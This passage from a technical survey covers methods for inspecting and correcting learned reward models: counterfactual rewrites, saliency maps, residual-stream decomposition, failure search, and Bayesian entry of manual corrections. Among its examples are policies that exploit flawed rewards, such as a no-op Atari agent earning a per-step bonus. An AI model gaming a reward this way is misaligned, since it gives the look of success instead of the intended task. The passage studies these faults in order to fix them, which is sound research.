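where $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is answer $y$ rewritten to have the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,0)$ is a rewrite that takes it away. In the example both versions now have clean spelling, both score 2.4, and the estimated effect of tone is zero, as it should be.

Reber and colleagues observed this problem when they rewrote real answers to the opposite sentiment and back again. The scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, did not return to their original values. They prove that averaging $\delta$ correctly estimates the attribute's effect if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. The first condition is doubtful for some attributes. A model will probably lengthen an answer when asked to make it more helpful and shorten it when asked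 to make it less helpful, so the estimate would still include the effect of length.

He and colleagues compared single rewrites with the originals, so their test has the spelling problem too. Requiring an explanation to pass both the addition and removal tests gives some protection, because fixing typos makes the addition test easier to pass and the removal test harder. But it also means some correct explanations will have failed because of a clumsy rewrite.

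Averages don't explain an individual score. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) instead examines single comparisons, changing an answer along a list of attributes and recording whether each change reverses the model's preference. The method isn't guaranteed to find a change that reverses the preference, so failing to find one doesn't rule out that an attribute matters. It also tests only the attributes on the list.

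An engineer with posterior samples of a reward model can measure how an attribute affects the reward in each sample. If flattery raises the reward in some samples and lowers it in others, she should collect comparisons between responses that differ only in flattery before she corrects the model.

### Contrasting trajectories

For a robot, the natural thing to vary is its course of action. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) pairs a short stretch of behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state, and shows the average reward of each. In its example, a car that drives straight gets an average reward of 4, and a car that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. The reward function may be penalising the swerve or the closeness to the other lane, and another comparison would be needed to tell which.

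Their algorithm searches for alternatives that score well on a weighted sum of six criteria: a large difference in reward, similar trajectories, pairs unlike those already shown, starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions, alternatives with high reward (as a stand-in for realism), and short clips.

The test used a small grid world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. The researchers learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations, then trained a neural network on 800 of the contrasting pairs as a substitute for a human reader. On new pairs, the network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, explaining at most 36 per cent of its variance. The network learned most from pairs with large reward differences. The study covers one reward function and no human readers, so it is hard to know how much an engineer would learn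 from the same pairs.

A contrast can also mislead if its clips end in the wrong place. In the earlier example of the robot and the two rooms, a contrast that stops at the door of room B would include the 5 points of shaping but not the −4 that offsets them, so B would look excellent. Shaping cancels if the two clips have the same start, end and number of steps. Wehner and colleagues' search matches the start and the length but not the end, so an engineer should add that condition.

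### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that the output is most sensitive to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell say they were the first to apply such methods to learned reward functions. For small images, they calculated the gradient, which is how much the reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. For Atari games, they blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded the change in reward.

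In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal block in either of two corners of a grid. It earned 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function received the images before and after each move. The true rule needs both images, because the agent hides the block when standing on it. But the saliency map showed that the learned function responded almost entirely to the later image. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible.

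They tested this with hand-made images. The function gave about 1 when the goal was deleted, as if the agent had succeeded. It gave about 0 when there were two goals and the agent covered one of them, and a large negative number when there were many goals. The saliency map alone would not have established this, since it shows where a function is sensitive but not what it computes there.

The wrong rule did surprisingly little harm. In a version with two goals, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly lower for everything else, so the best action stayed the same. Michaud and colleagues point out that adding an object that made goals disappear would completely change the agent's behavior, because the agent would head for that object.

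The Atari results were similar. In Seaquest, the learned reward function relied mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as a point is scored. In Breakout, the display changes one step late, so the function had to track the ball instead. When the researchers hid the display in Seaquest, the reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it reached 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. A saliency map can reveal that a reward model depends on the wrong thing, but an engineer has to train a policy, or at least check how the model ranks whole trajectories, to find out whether the dependence matters. Michaud and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security", since the reward can be wrong even when the map looks clean.

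### Splitting a score along the reward head

Reward models for text are usually transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and their structure allows a more exact accounting of the score. A transformer processes text in layers, each with an attention part that moves information between words and an MLP part that transforms the information at each word. Every part adds its output to a running sum, a list of numbers called the residual stream. The reward head, a single list of weights $w$, turns the final state of the stream at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score.

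Because the stream is a sum, the score is a sum too. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes it as

$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\bigl(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\bigr) + b,$$

where $h_0$ is the initial state, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP part in layer $\ell$, and $b$ is a constant. As an invented example with one layer, let $w=(2,-1)$, $b=0.5$, $h_0=(0.5,0)$, $a=(1,2)$ and $m=(1,-1)$. The initial state contributes 1, attention contributes $2-2=0$ and the MLP contributes $2+1=3$. With the constant, the score is 4.5.

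The attention part can affect the score even though its contribution is zero, because the MLP computes its output from what attention has put into the stream. Suppose that without the attention output, the MLP would produce $(-1,0)$. The score would then be $1-2+0.5=-0.5$, which is 5 points lower. Real models also rescale the stream just before the head, so a part can affect the score by changing the overall size of the stream. The formula treats this rescaling as fixed.

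Nadaf applied the method to two open reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs per model. The pairs covered helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. The breakdown is only approximate for ArmoRM because Nadaf used the average of its 19 heads, while the model mixes them differently depending on the prompt.

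The size of a part's contribution did not predict how much the score changed when Nadaf intervened on that part using activation patching. This method replaces the part's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer, reruns the model and records the change in score. Across the 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution size and patching effect size averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On a helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but the first two had the largest patching effects, at 30.3 and 11.5.

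These correlations come from six of the 695 pairs, three per model. Patching every part takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds to compute the contributions, so patching all 695 would have taken nearly 350 hours per model.

The patching is also questionable. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, where other paths make up for a missing late part. But only the rescaling step and the head come after the last MLP, so nothing could make up for it, and replacing its output at the last token should change the score noticeably. The procedure is a likelier explanation. It copies outputs position by position up to the length of the shorter text, so if the rejected answer is shorter, the last token keeps its original output and patching the last MLP has no effect. An effect of 30 points, nearly five times the average score gap for helpfulness pairs, may come from feeding the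 later layers a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, a risk that Nadaf acknowledges. The experiment gives engineers no reason to treat contributions as causes, but it is only weak evidence that contributions and causal effects are generally unrelated.

The library also looks for directions in the stream that correspond to a concept, and measures how closely each one aligns with $w$. In Skywork, the directions labelled "confidence" and "hedging" both aligned with higher reward, at 0.26 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect alignment. A model can hardly reward both confidence and hedging, so the two directions probably share something else, perhaps a trait of the example texts used to find them. The "agreement" direction had the highest alignment, at 0.34, yet in the library's direct test Skywork scored honest corrections well above flattering agreement, though that test had only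 two pairs. Even so, deleting a direction from the weights, as HARVE does with hacking directions, would require better evidence than the direction's label.

### Searching for failures

The methods above mostly examine scores that an engineer has already picked out. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model's own scores to search for failures that nobody has noticed. Their method is called REFORM. To find good answers with scores that are too low, it starts with a language model trained to write good answers. At each step it takes the five most likely next tokens and picks the token $v$ that minimises

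$$r(x,y_{<i}v)-\alpha\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $\pi$ is the language model's probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fluency. (The paper prints a plus sign here, which would favour unlikely tokens, so the minus sign follows its stated aim.) To find bad answers with scores that are too high, REFORM starts with a model trained on reversed preferences and steers it towards high reward.

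The researchers compared REFORM with random changes and with attribute-based rewriting in the style of *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, on two sets of safety-related preference data. Both baselines found bad answers that scored too high, and REFORM did reasonably well on those too. Only REFORM found good answers that scored too low. Which good answers score too low depends on the particular reward model, and neither baseline uses that model's scores to guide its changes.

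The search needs a way to check that each new answer is still good. Pathmanathan and Huang asked Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to rate how harmful each new answer was, and counted it as good if the rating was close to that of the original preferred answer. But "preferred" only means better than the alternative. In one of their examples, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers and the preferred answer describes ways to do it, so a low score for a variant of that answer is hardly an error. If the judge models share a flaw with the reward model, such as overrating fluent wrong answers, the search will miss those failures. The automated search for flaws that precedes Malomgré and Simoens's patches has the same limitation.

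REFORM finds examples of failures but not their causes, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. Training on those examples alone can also make the reward model much less accurate. Fine-tuning the existing model on just the failures reduced its accuracy on one dataset from 68.8 to 51.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. Adding the failures to the full training data and training a new model from scratch reduced accuracy only to 67.0 per cent, and the new model held up better on average against padding, repetition and misspellings.

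### Inspecting groups of behaviours

A search may return hundreds of examples, and an engineer needs to see which ones are similar. In *Interactive Reward Tuning*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues built an interface that shows each behaviour as a point on a map, with similar movements close together. The user selects a group and sees sample videos, the reward weights behind them, and charts of joint angles and other measurements over time. If the curves in a chart lie close together, the behaviours are alike, and a few videos are enough to judge them all.

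In the worked example, the user wants a simulated walker to do the splits, and the map shows two clusters. In the larger one, the walker falls over with its body straight, and the weights favour a straight torso and straight legs. The other cluster contains real attempts, some of which end with the torso on the ground. The charts show the torso's height dropping to zero in those cases, so the user can filter them out without watching every video.

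Shi and colleagues tested the approach only with simulated users, who looked for a target among 200 random points on a plane. After 15 queries, these users came closer to the target than with pairwise comparisons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.954 against 0.929 under one model of human error and 0.972 against 0.904 under another. The simulation assumes that the map places similar behaviours together, which real maps may not do. The interface also handles only rewards that are weighted sums of known terms, but an engineer could use such a map with any reward model by colouring each point by its score. A single high score among low neighbours suggests a different fault from a cluster of high scores.

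### One bad value, a wrong feature or a missing feature

The right correction depends on the kind of fault. A model with one bad value scores one case wrong but similar cases correctly. A model with a wrong feature rewards something irrelevant, such as the score display in Seaquest. A model with a missing feature doesn't respond to something that matters.

For the medical answer, she can write versions that vary length and dose separately, across many questions, and average the scores. Suppose she gets these results:

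| | Right dose | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Short answer | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The model gives 2 points for length and 0.1 for the right dose, so it has both a wrong feature and a missing one. If she removed only the reward for length, the model would still predict that just 52 or 53 people in 100 prefer the right dose to the wrong one. If answers with the wrong dose had averaged about 2 at either length, and only the original answer had scored 6, the fault would be one bad value.

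| Test | One bad value | Wrong feature | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the answer but keep its content | The score moves to about where it should be | The error stays while the feature stays | The error stays |
| Change the suspected irrelevant feature in other answers | Little change | The scores shift in the same direction | Little change |
| Change what should matter in other answers | The scores respond properly | The scores respond, but the irrelevant feature can outweigh them | Little change |

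Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for each attribute in tests of this kind. If an attribute had no effect, the chance of the score rising in 24 or more of 30 independent pairs would be below 1 in 1,000.

A local patch or an override works best when a single value is wrong, though the person correcting the model should also check whether mislabelled comparisons caused the error. Local patches work poorly when the model relies on a wrong feature, because every place the feature occurs would need its own patch. New data can target the feature directly. For example, He and colleagues keep the preferred answer unchanged, add the irrelevant feature to the rejected answer, and fine-tune the reward model on the resulting pairs.

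When a feature is missing, the engineer has to find out whether the information reaches the model. She can train a small classifier on the model's internal states to separate right doses from wrong ones. If the classifier works on new examples, the information is there, and more comparisons may be enough to make the score depend on it. Ellis and colleagues' robot was in a similar position, since its reward function had a weight for mud but the demonstrations contained no mud. If the information isn't in the input, no edit to the model will help. A reward model whose only input is a camera image must give the same score to a full cup and an empty one that look identical, and any correction that lowers one score lowers both. The engineer then has to add a sensor or put a check outside the model.

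## Entering a correction as evidence or as a fixed value

An engineer who has found a wrong score and its likely cause can enter the correction in two ways. She can treat her judgement as one more piece of evidence about the reward function and update the posterior, or she can fix the value so that no data, past or future, can change it. The same number can leave the reward model in very different states depending on which she chooses. In both cases, she has to understand correctly what the number means in the model.

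### What a single reward value means

Suppose a reward model scores three behaviours at −2, −3 and −5. If an engineer tries to discourage the worst one by setting its reward to zero, it becomes the best of the three. If the scores had been 12, 11 and 9, the same change would have kept it in last place, 11 points behind the next one. Both sets of scores fit the same comparisons equally well because the gaps between them are the same.

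How fully data can determine a reward value depends on the kind of data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* analyses several kinds, assuming unlimited data. If people compare clips of any length from any starting point, and choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The choices also determine the zero point, because people can compare a single step with an empty clip. If they compare only whole episodes from the start, potential-based shaping can still move reward from one step to another without affecting any choice.

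People who never make mistakes provide less information. Doubling every reward would leave their choices unchanged, so the data don't determine the scale. When people sometimes choose the worse clip, how often they do so shows how large the gap in reward is. The paper points out that this relies heavily on the formula giving the right rate of mistakes.

Values can also lose their meaning when the surroundings change. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes equally often. Rewards of 3 and −1 for the outcomes average 1, and so do rewards of 0 and 2, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two reward functions. In a building where the first outcome always happens, the action is worth 3 under one function and 0 under the other. The paper proves that demonstrations don't limit the average reward for actions whose outcomes have changed. The proof assumes that the reward depends on the outcome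 as well as the action.

An engineer can avoid some of this trouble by stating a correction as a gap from a familiar behaviour, such as "one point worse than standing still". She can also calculate the gap from the share $p$ of people she thinks would choose standing still. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.9 points when $p = 0.95$.

### One correction entered three ways

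Suppose a household robot's reward is a weighted sum of two features, its speed and the directness of its route. Standing still scores zero on both features, so its reward is zero for any weights, and it can serve as the reference. The posterior over the weights is Gaussian, with means of 1.0 for speed and 0.5 for directness, a variance of 0.25 for each weight, and a covariance of 0.15. Because the covariance is positive, a higher weight on speed tends to come with a higher weight on directness.

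The engineer sees the robot hurrying along a detour, past a toddler. This state has features (1, 0), and she judges it to be worth −1. To enter that as evidence, she also has to state how far off her numbers tend to be. Suppose their errors have a variance of $\sigma^2=0.25$. The updated means $\mu'$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma'$ are

$$\mu'=\mu+k\,(y-x^\top\mu),\qquad \Sigma'=\Sigma-k\,x^\top\Sigma,\qquad k=\frac{\Sigma x}{x^\top\Sigma x+\sigma^2},$$

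where $x$ holds the features of the state and $y$ is the value she gives it. The term in brackets is the gap between her value and the current mean, here $-1-1=-2$, and $k$ sets how far each weight moves for each point of that gap. In this case $\Sigma x=(0.25, 0.15)$ and the denominator is 0.5, so $k=(0.5, 0.3)$. The speed weight falls by 1 to 0, and the directness weight falls by 0.6 to −0.1. Their variances become 0.125 and 0.205.

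Entering the correction as a fixed value uses the same calculation with $\sigma^2=0$. Then $k=(1, 0.6)$, the weights become −1 and −0.7, and their variances become 0 and 0.16. The engineer could also write an exception that returns −1 for this one state and leaves both weights unchanged.

| State | Features | Before | As evidence | As a fixed value | As an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurrying past the toddler | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
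| Slow, on a direct route | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fast, on a direct route | (1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | 1.5 |
| Standing still | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The engineer said nothing about directness, but both updates changed the sign of its weight. With the correction entered as a fixed value, standing still now scores higher than everything else in the table, and with it entered as evidence, nothing scores higher than standing still. A policy trained on either reward could stop moving.

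If the reward is a weighted sum of these two features, the change of sign in the directness weight is a sound inference. The earlier data made the two weights positively correlated, so learning that the speed weight is much lower is a reason to lower the directness weight too. Setting speed to −1 by hand and leaving directness at 0.5 would ignore this correlation. Under the original posterior, that pair of weights is about 90 times less probable than −1 for speed and −0.7 for directness.

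The formula for $\Sigma'$ doesn't contain $y$, so the posterior would have narrowed just as much if the engineer had agreed with the model and typed 1. With the fixed value, the variance is zero only because she set $\sigma^2=0$, and no observation supports that certainty. It is also permanent, because a weight with zero variance has a zero in $k$ for every later observation.

### When the demanded value is far from the posterior

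Before the correction, the state's reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the engineer's value of −1 was four standard deviations below the mean. If the posterior was right, the chance of a value at least that far from the mean was about 1 in 16,000. Allowing for errors in her number raises the chance to about 1 in 200, which is still low enough for her to investigate. She may have misjudged the state, the posterior may be too narrow, or the features may leave out something that matters, as they do here with the toddler.

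Suppose she adds a feature that equals 1 when a child is nearby. Its weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, independent of the others. The state now has features (1, 0, 1), and −1 is only about one standard deviation from the mean. Entering the same evidence gives weights of 0.89 for speed, 0.43 for directness and −1.78 for a child nearby. Hurrying past a child is now worth −0.89, and hurrying down an empty corridor is still worth 0.89. If the new weight had a smaller starting variance, the correction would change the speed and directness weights more. To use the new feature, the robot also needs a sensor that can detect children.

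The exception avoids damage to the other weights, but it covers only the state that the engineer saw. If the robot passes the toddler slightly more slowly, with features (0.9, 0), the reward goes back up to 0.9. A kernel patch extends an exception to points near the chosen one, which helps only if states with a child nearby are close together in the model.

If nobody notices the missing feature, the evidence update also gives a misleading result. The data supported a value near 1 and the engineer a value near −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The updated estimate is 0, two standard deviations from both, with less uncertainty than either source had. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study this situation in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. They point out that two sources will conflict if the assumed model of one or both is wrong, and that using a broader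 distribution over reward functions is then better than multiplying the likelihoods.

A crude way to do so here is to keep both bell curves, centred on 1 and −1, and give each a probability of one half. The mean is still 0, but the variance is 1.25 instead of 0.125. Value at risk at the 5 per cent level is then about −1.6, compared with −0.6 after the ordinary update, so a cautious policy would continue to avoid the state. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed a more refined method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, and tested it in a toy environment. All the methods they compared had to trade caution against informativeness.

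### Early work on hand-written rewards

The idea of treating a hand-set reward as evidence goes back to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The paper used small planning problems and rewards that were weighted sums of features, so its results are a poor guide to how well the approach would work in a large reward model. Its reasoning still applies whenever someone sets a reward by hand.

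A designer who writes a reward function usually tests it in a few environments and adjusts it until the robot behaves well there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore take the written weights $\tilde w$ as a clue to the true weights $w^*$, and assume that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\xi$ is a path the robot would take there under the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ is the path's features. Designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in training. A large $\beta$ means high trust in the designer, much as a small $\sigma^2$ does in the household robot example. One approximation of the method treats the robot as having seen $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour the written reward produces.

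In their test domain, Lavaland, a robot has to reach a target over dirt and grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't mention it, and a literal reading of the reward gives lava a weight of 0. But on that map, a true weight of −10 would lead to the same behaviour as a true weight of 0. The written reward is therefore no evidence for either weight over the other, and both keep their prior probabilities.

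The test maps were 5 per cent lava. The researchers' robot sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them, and it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numerical measurements of the terrain and no lava label. It still did well when the written reward applied directly to the measurements, but all methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was fairly likely to meet at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as a target. The researchers' robot had a harder inference to make because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a weighted sum of the raw measurements as the reward.

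Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran into the problem of the zero point. Suppose a robot plans for the worst sampled reward function and must choose between two actions. If someone re-encodes the features so that the second action's features are all zero, its reward is zero in every sample. The robot then picks the second action unless the first is better in every sample, even though the task hasn't changed. The researchers dealt with this by measuring rewards against a reference. Using the average features from training worked best, though they expected the best choice to depend on the situation.

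They also concede that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things as well as lava. Their error model assumes that designers' mistakes are independent, and they left experiments with human designers for later. Still, the method offers a useful warning that if a feature never appeared in the engineer's tests, a zero weight she left in place is not evidence of the feature's value.

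Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) did include human designers in a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They let people write a separate reward for each environment instead of having to find one set of weights that worked everywhere. They then multiplied the likelihoods of the separate rewards to get a posterior, and planned with its mean. Thirty people tuned rewards for five grid worlds, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase.

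Averaged over both tasks, the separate method took 51 per cent less time and led to 70 per cent less regret (the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments. In further tests, it had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, but not when it contained two or all five. With three, seven or nine environments, the time saved was no longer statistically significant. Participants were shown the desired path, so they did not have to decide what good behaviour was, which is often the hard part of a correction.

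An engineer can use the same approach to correct a reward in one setting without claiming that her number holds everywhere. But multiplying the likelihoods assumes that her errors are independent across settings. If she misjudges the same thing in all five settings, the posterior narrows around her mistake, just as the members of an ensemble can agree because they share an error.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) compares two other ways of combining a hand-written reward with a learned one. The first centres the prior on the hand-written weights, with a standard deviation that controls how far the data can shift the estimate from them. The second infers a reward separately and adds it to the hand-written one. Addition works even if the two rewards use different features, but neither method removes the conflict when they favour different behaviour.

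### Ranking a bad policy below the demonstrations

An engineer who doesn't trust herself to pick a number can enter a ranking instead. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with Atari games. Its method, Bayesian REX, trains a network to summarise each game screen as 64 features, then freezes the network and samples only the weights on those features. With 66 preference labels, it produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

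In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the researchers noticed that longer games tended to have higher predicted rewards. They suspected that the learned reward included a small bonus for every time step, and tested this with a "no-op" policy that never acts. It survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped the game, and scored no points. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, which scored about 2,587 points.

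The no-op policy earned only about 0.001 per step, and the better policy about 0.019. An engineer looking at single rewards would have seen nothing wrong with 0.001. Subtracting 0.002 from every step's reward would have lowered the no-op policy's return to about −97 and the better policy's only to about 52. The zero point matters a great deal when some behaviours last much longer than others.

In Beam Rider, the low end of the posterior exposed the no-op policy, which had a value at risk of −1,557 at the 5 per cent level. In Breakout, where the no-op policy never releases the ball, the low end was misleading because the lowest value belonged to the best player, a policy trained on the most probable reward function. That policy played far better than any demonstration, so the data contained little information about the situations it reached. Brown and colleagues then added one game from each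 of these two policies to the 12 demonstrations, ranking the good player's game above all 12 and the no-op game below them, and sampled the posterior again.

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean before | Low end before | Mean after | Low end after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained policy | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
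| No-op | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

The two new rankings put all three policies in the right order, both on the mean and at the low end, without anyone having to decide what an idle step was worth. Ranking one item below 12 demonstrations amounts to 12 comparisons, so it carries more weight than it may seem to.

But the researchers re-scored the same two policies that had supplied the new games, which makes the test rather easy. A policy that moves the paddle without releasing the ball could still score well. The result would be more convincing if they had trained a new policy on the corrected reward and found that it didn't learn another way to waste time.

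### Feedback that rules reward functions out

An engineer can also correct the reasons behind a reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) introduces REVEALE, a method that starts from the posterior that Bayesian REX produces. A tester picks a state and sees its reward and how much each feature influences that reward. If the explanation looks wrong, she sees another one from a different sampled reward function and says which is closer to the truth.

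One example is a self-driving car whose training data show dogs only with people. A reward for stopping only when a person is present fits the data as well as a reward for stopping for people or dogs. A tester who sees that "dog" has almost no influence on the learned reward can reject the person-only explanation, even though no recording shows a dog alone.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, REVEALE treats each answer as a hard constraint. Reward functions that satisfy all the answers keep their relative probabilities, and the rest get a probability of zero. If the explanations pointed in random directions, each answer would on average halve the set of possible weights, and seven answers would remove 99 per cent of it. Real explanations are less varied, and Mahmud and colleagues used 64 answers per task. For neural-network rewards, they replaced the hard constraint with a penalty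 in the training loss, and someone has to choose how strong the penalty is.

They tested the method in five small simulated domains. In a version of Lavaland, the average reward rose from −7.7 with rankings of trajectories alone to −2.5, the best possible, when the explanations showed the gradient of the reward. More trajectories didn't help after the first 128, because they contained nothing about the new situations.

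The results in the dog-walking domain are more worrying. The average reward was −4.2 without feedback on explanations, −2.0 with gradients, and −15.6 with saliency maps. These maps use absolute values, so they can show that dogs matter but not whether the car should be rewarded or penalised for stopping. Enforcing the answers as hard constraints did harm, even though they were correct, because they left out the sign.

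The method also assumes that every answer is right, so a single mistake can give the true reward function a probability of zero, which no later data can raise. If two answers contradict each other, no reward function satisfies both and the posterior doesn't exist. A simple remedy is to allow for mistakes. If the tester errs 5 per cent of the time, a wrong answer divides the odds of the true reward function against a rival that fits the answer by 19, and one correct answer that separates the two restores those odds.

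### How much to trust each source

Recent work combines several kinds of feedback in one posterior. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, give comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops a likelihood each, and fit a single distribution over rewards to all of them by variational inference. Their treatment of ratings is useful for manual corrections. For a behaviour with return $g$, the probability of rating $k$ on a scale from 1 to $K$ is

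$$P(\text{rating } k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,g-c_k}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,g-c_{k-1}}},$$

where $c_1$ to $c_{K-1}$ are the borders between neighbouring ratings, $c_0$ is minus infinity and $c_K$ is plus infinity. The borders don't have to be evenly spaced, and a rating of 4 doesn't mean a reward of 4.

Suppose there are three ratings, with borders at returns of −1 and 1. A behaviour with a return of 2 gets the lowest rating about 5 per cent of the time, and one with a return of −2 gets it 73 per cent of the time. The lowest rating is therefore strong evidence against a return of 2. But it hardly distinguishes −5 from −10, because a behaviour gets the lowest rating 98 per cent of the time at −5 and nearly 100 per cent of the time at −10. An engineer who is sure that a behaviour is unacceptable, but not how many points to take off, can enter the lowest rating without making up a number.

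Baur and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds and three standard control tasks, with simulated feedback. On a scale where 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward, using all four kinds of feedback together scored between 93.5 and 100. Averaging separately trained reward models did much worse, scoring 55 and 47 on two of the grid worlds, where the joint posterior scored 100 and 95. This counts against keeping corrections in a separate reward model and averaging it with the main one. More feedback didn't always help. On a lunar-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while all four kinds together scored 93.5.

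The researchers also made the likelihoods wrong on purpose in two of the grid worlds, each with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration as feedback. When they corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops, the joint method kept at least 90 per cent of its performance. When the method assumed a more reliable demonstrator than the one who had produced the data, performance fell to 38 per cent in one grid world and 50 per cent in the other. These are averages over ten runs with wide error margins, but the drop is large. Giving a single demonstration too much weight was enough to spoil the result, and a manual correction with too small a $\sigma^2$ carries the same risk.

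An engineer can estimate $\sigma^2$ by averaging the squared differences between her earlier corrections and a human panel's later decisions. Errors of 0.4, −0.6, 0.5 and −0.5 give about 0.25, although four corrections are too few for a reliable figure. The estimate also misses any bias she shares with the panel.

### Choosing between them

A claim about what people want should be entered as evidence, because it can be wrong and other data can help show whether it is. After the evidence update in the household robot example, hurrying past the toddler had a mean reward of 0. If ten later observations, each as noisy as the engineer's, put its value at 1, the mean rises to 0.83. This improves the estimate if the engineer misjudged the scene, but makes it worse if she was the only one who noticed the toddler.

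Earlier data can also outweigh her correction. If the variance of the speed weight had been 0.01 instead of 0.25, her correction would have moved the mean only from 1 to 0.92. Entering the correction ten times, or shrinking $\sigma^2$ until the score looks right, would be an override recorded as evidence, and anyone who later reads the posterior would think real data had made it narrow. If she has good reason to think the old data are biased, she should give them less weight or remove them, and say so.

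A fixed value suits a decision that no number of comparisons should reverse, such as a legal limit or an operator's rule about keeping to the right in corridors. Such a rule is not information about the annotators' preferences, so it should not change the weights on speed and directness. It belongs in an exception or a rule applied to the model's output, which leaves the learned posterior intact. The posterior can then keep learning from new data, and the engineer can occasionally compare the learned value with the fixed one. A growing gap between them is a reason to question the rule, though not proof that it is wrong.

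Conditioning the posterior itself on an exact value, as in the fixed-value column of the first table, is rarely justified. The main exception is a value that is true by definition, such as a reward of zero for the reference behaviour, which only sets the zero point of the scale.

Even with a fixed penalty, the robot will take an action that earns more reward than it loses. If hurrying past the toddler loses the robot 1 point but saves time worth 3, the policy will hurry, even though it applies the engineer's value exactly. To rule an action out entirely, she needs a runtime check that blocks it.

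## Lowering the reward in one region

A local patch lowers the reward of a state and of those near it, unlike an exception for a single state. It is hard to do this without also lowering the reward for good behaviour nearby. Malomgré and Simoens's patching method relies on a reward model that keeps its learned score separate from the final reward.

### A learned score and an editable mapping

Malomgré and Simoens built this separation into Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning, their proposal for learning a reward without training a policy. Leaving out a factor that can fade the reward over time, their objective is

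$$\max_{\theta,\psi}\;\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_E}[g_\psi(E_\theta(s))]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_{\text{neg}}}[g_\psi(E_\theta(s))]\bigr),$$

where $D_E$ is a set of states that an expert visited and $D_{\text{neg}}$ a set of bad states. The evaluator $E_\theta$ gives each state a score, and the mapping $g_\psi$ turns the score into a reward. The set of bad states is optional.

The patching experiments use MoE-GUIDE, a reward model from *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025). It uses one or more autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a few numbers, called the latent vector, and then rebuild the input from them. The autoencoders are trained only on the expert's states, so they rebuild those states accurately and usually rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A small reconstruction error therefore suggests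 that the expert might have visited that state. If there are several autoencoders, a gating network sets how much each one contributes for a given state.

The mapping turns the reconstruction error $L$ into a reward between 0 and 1:

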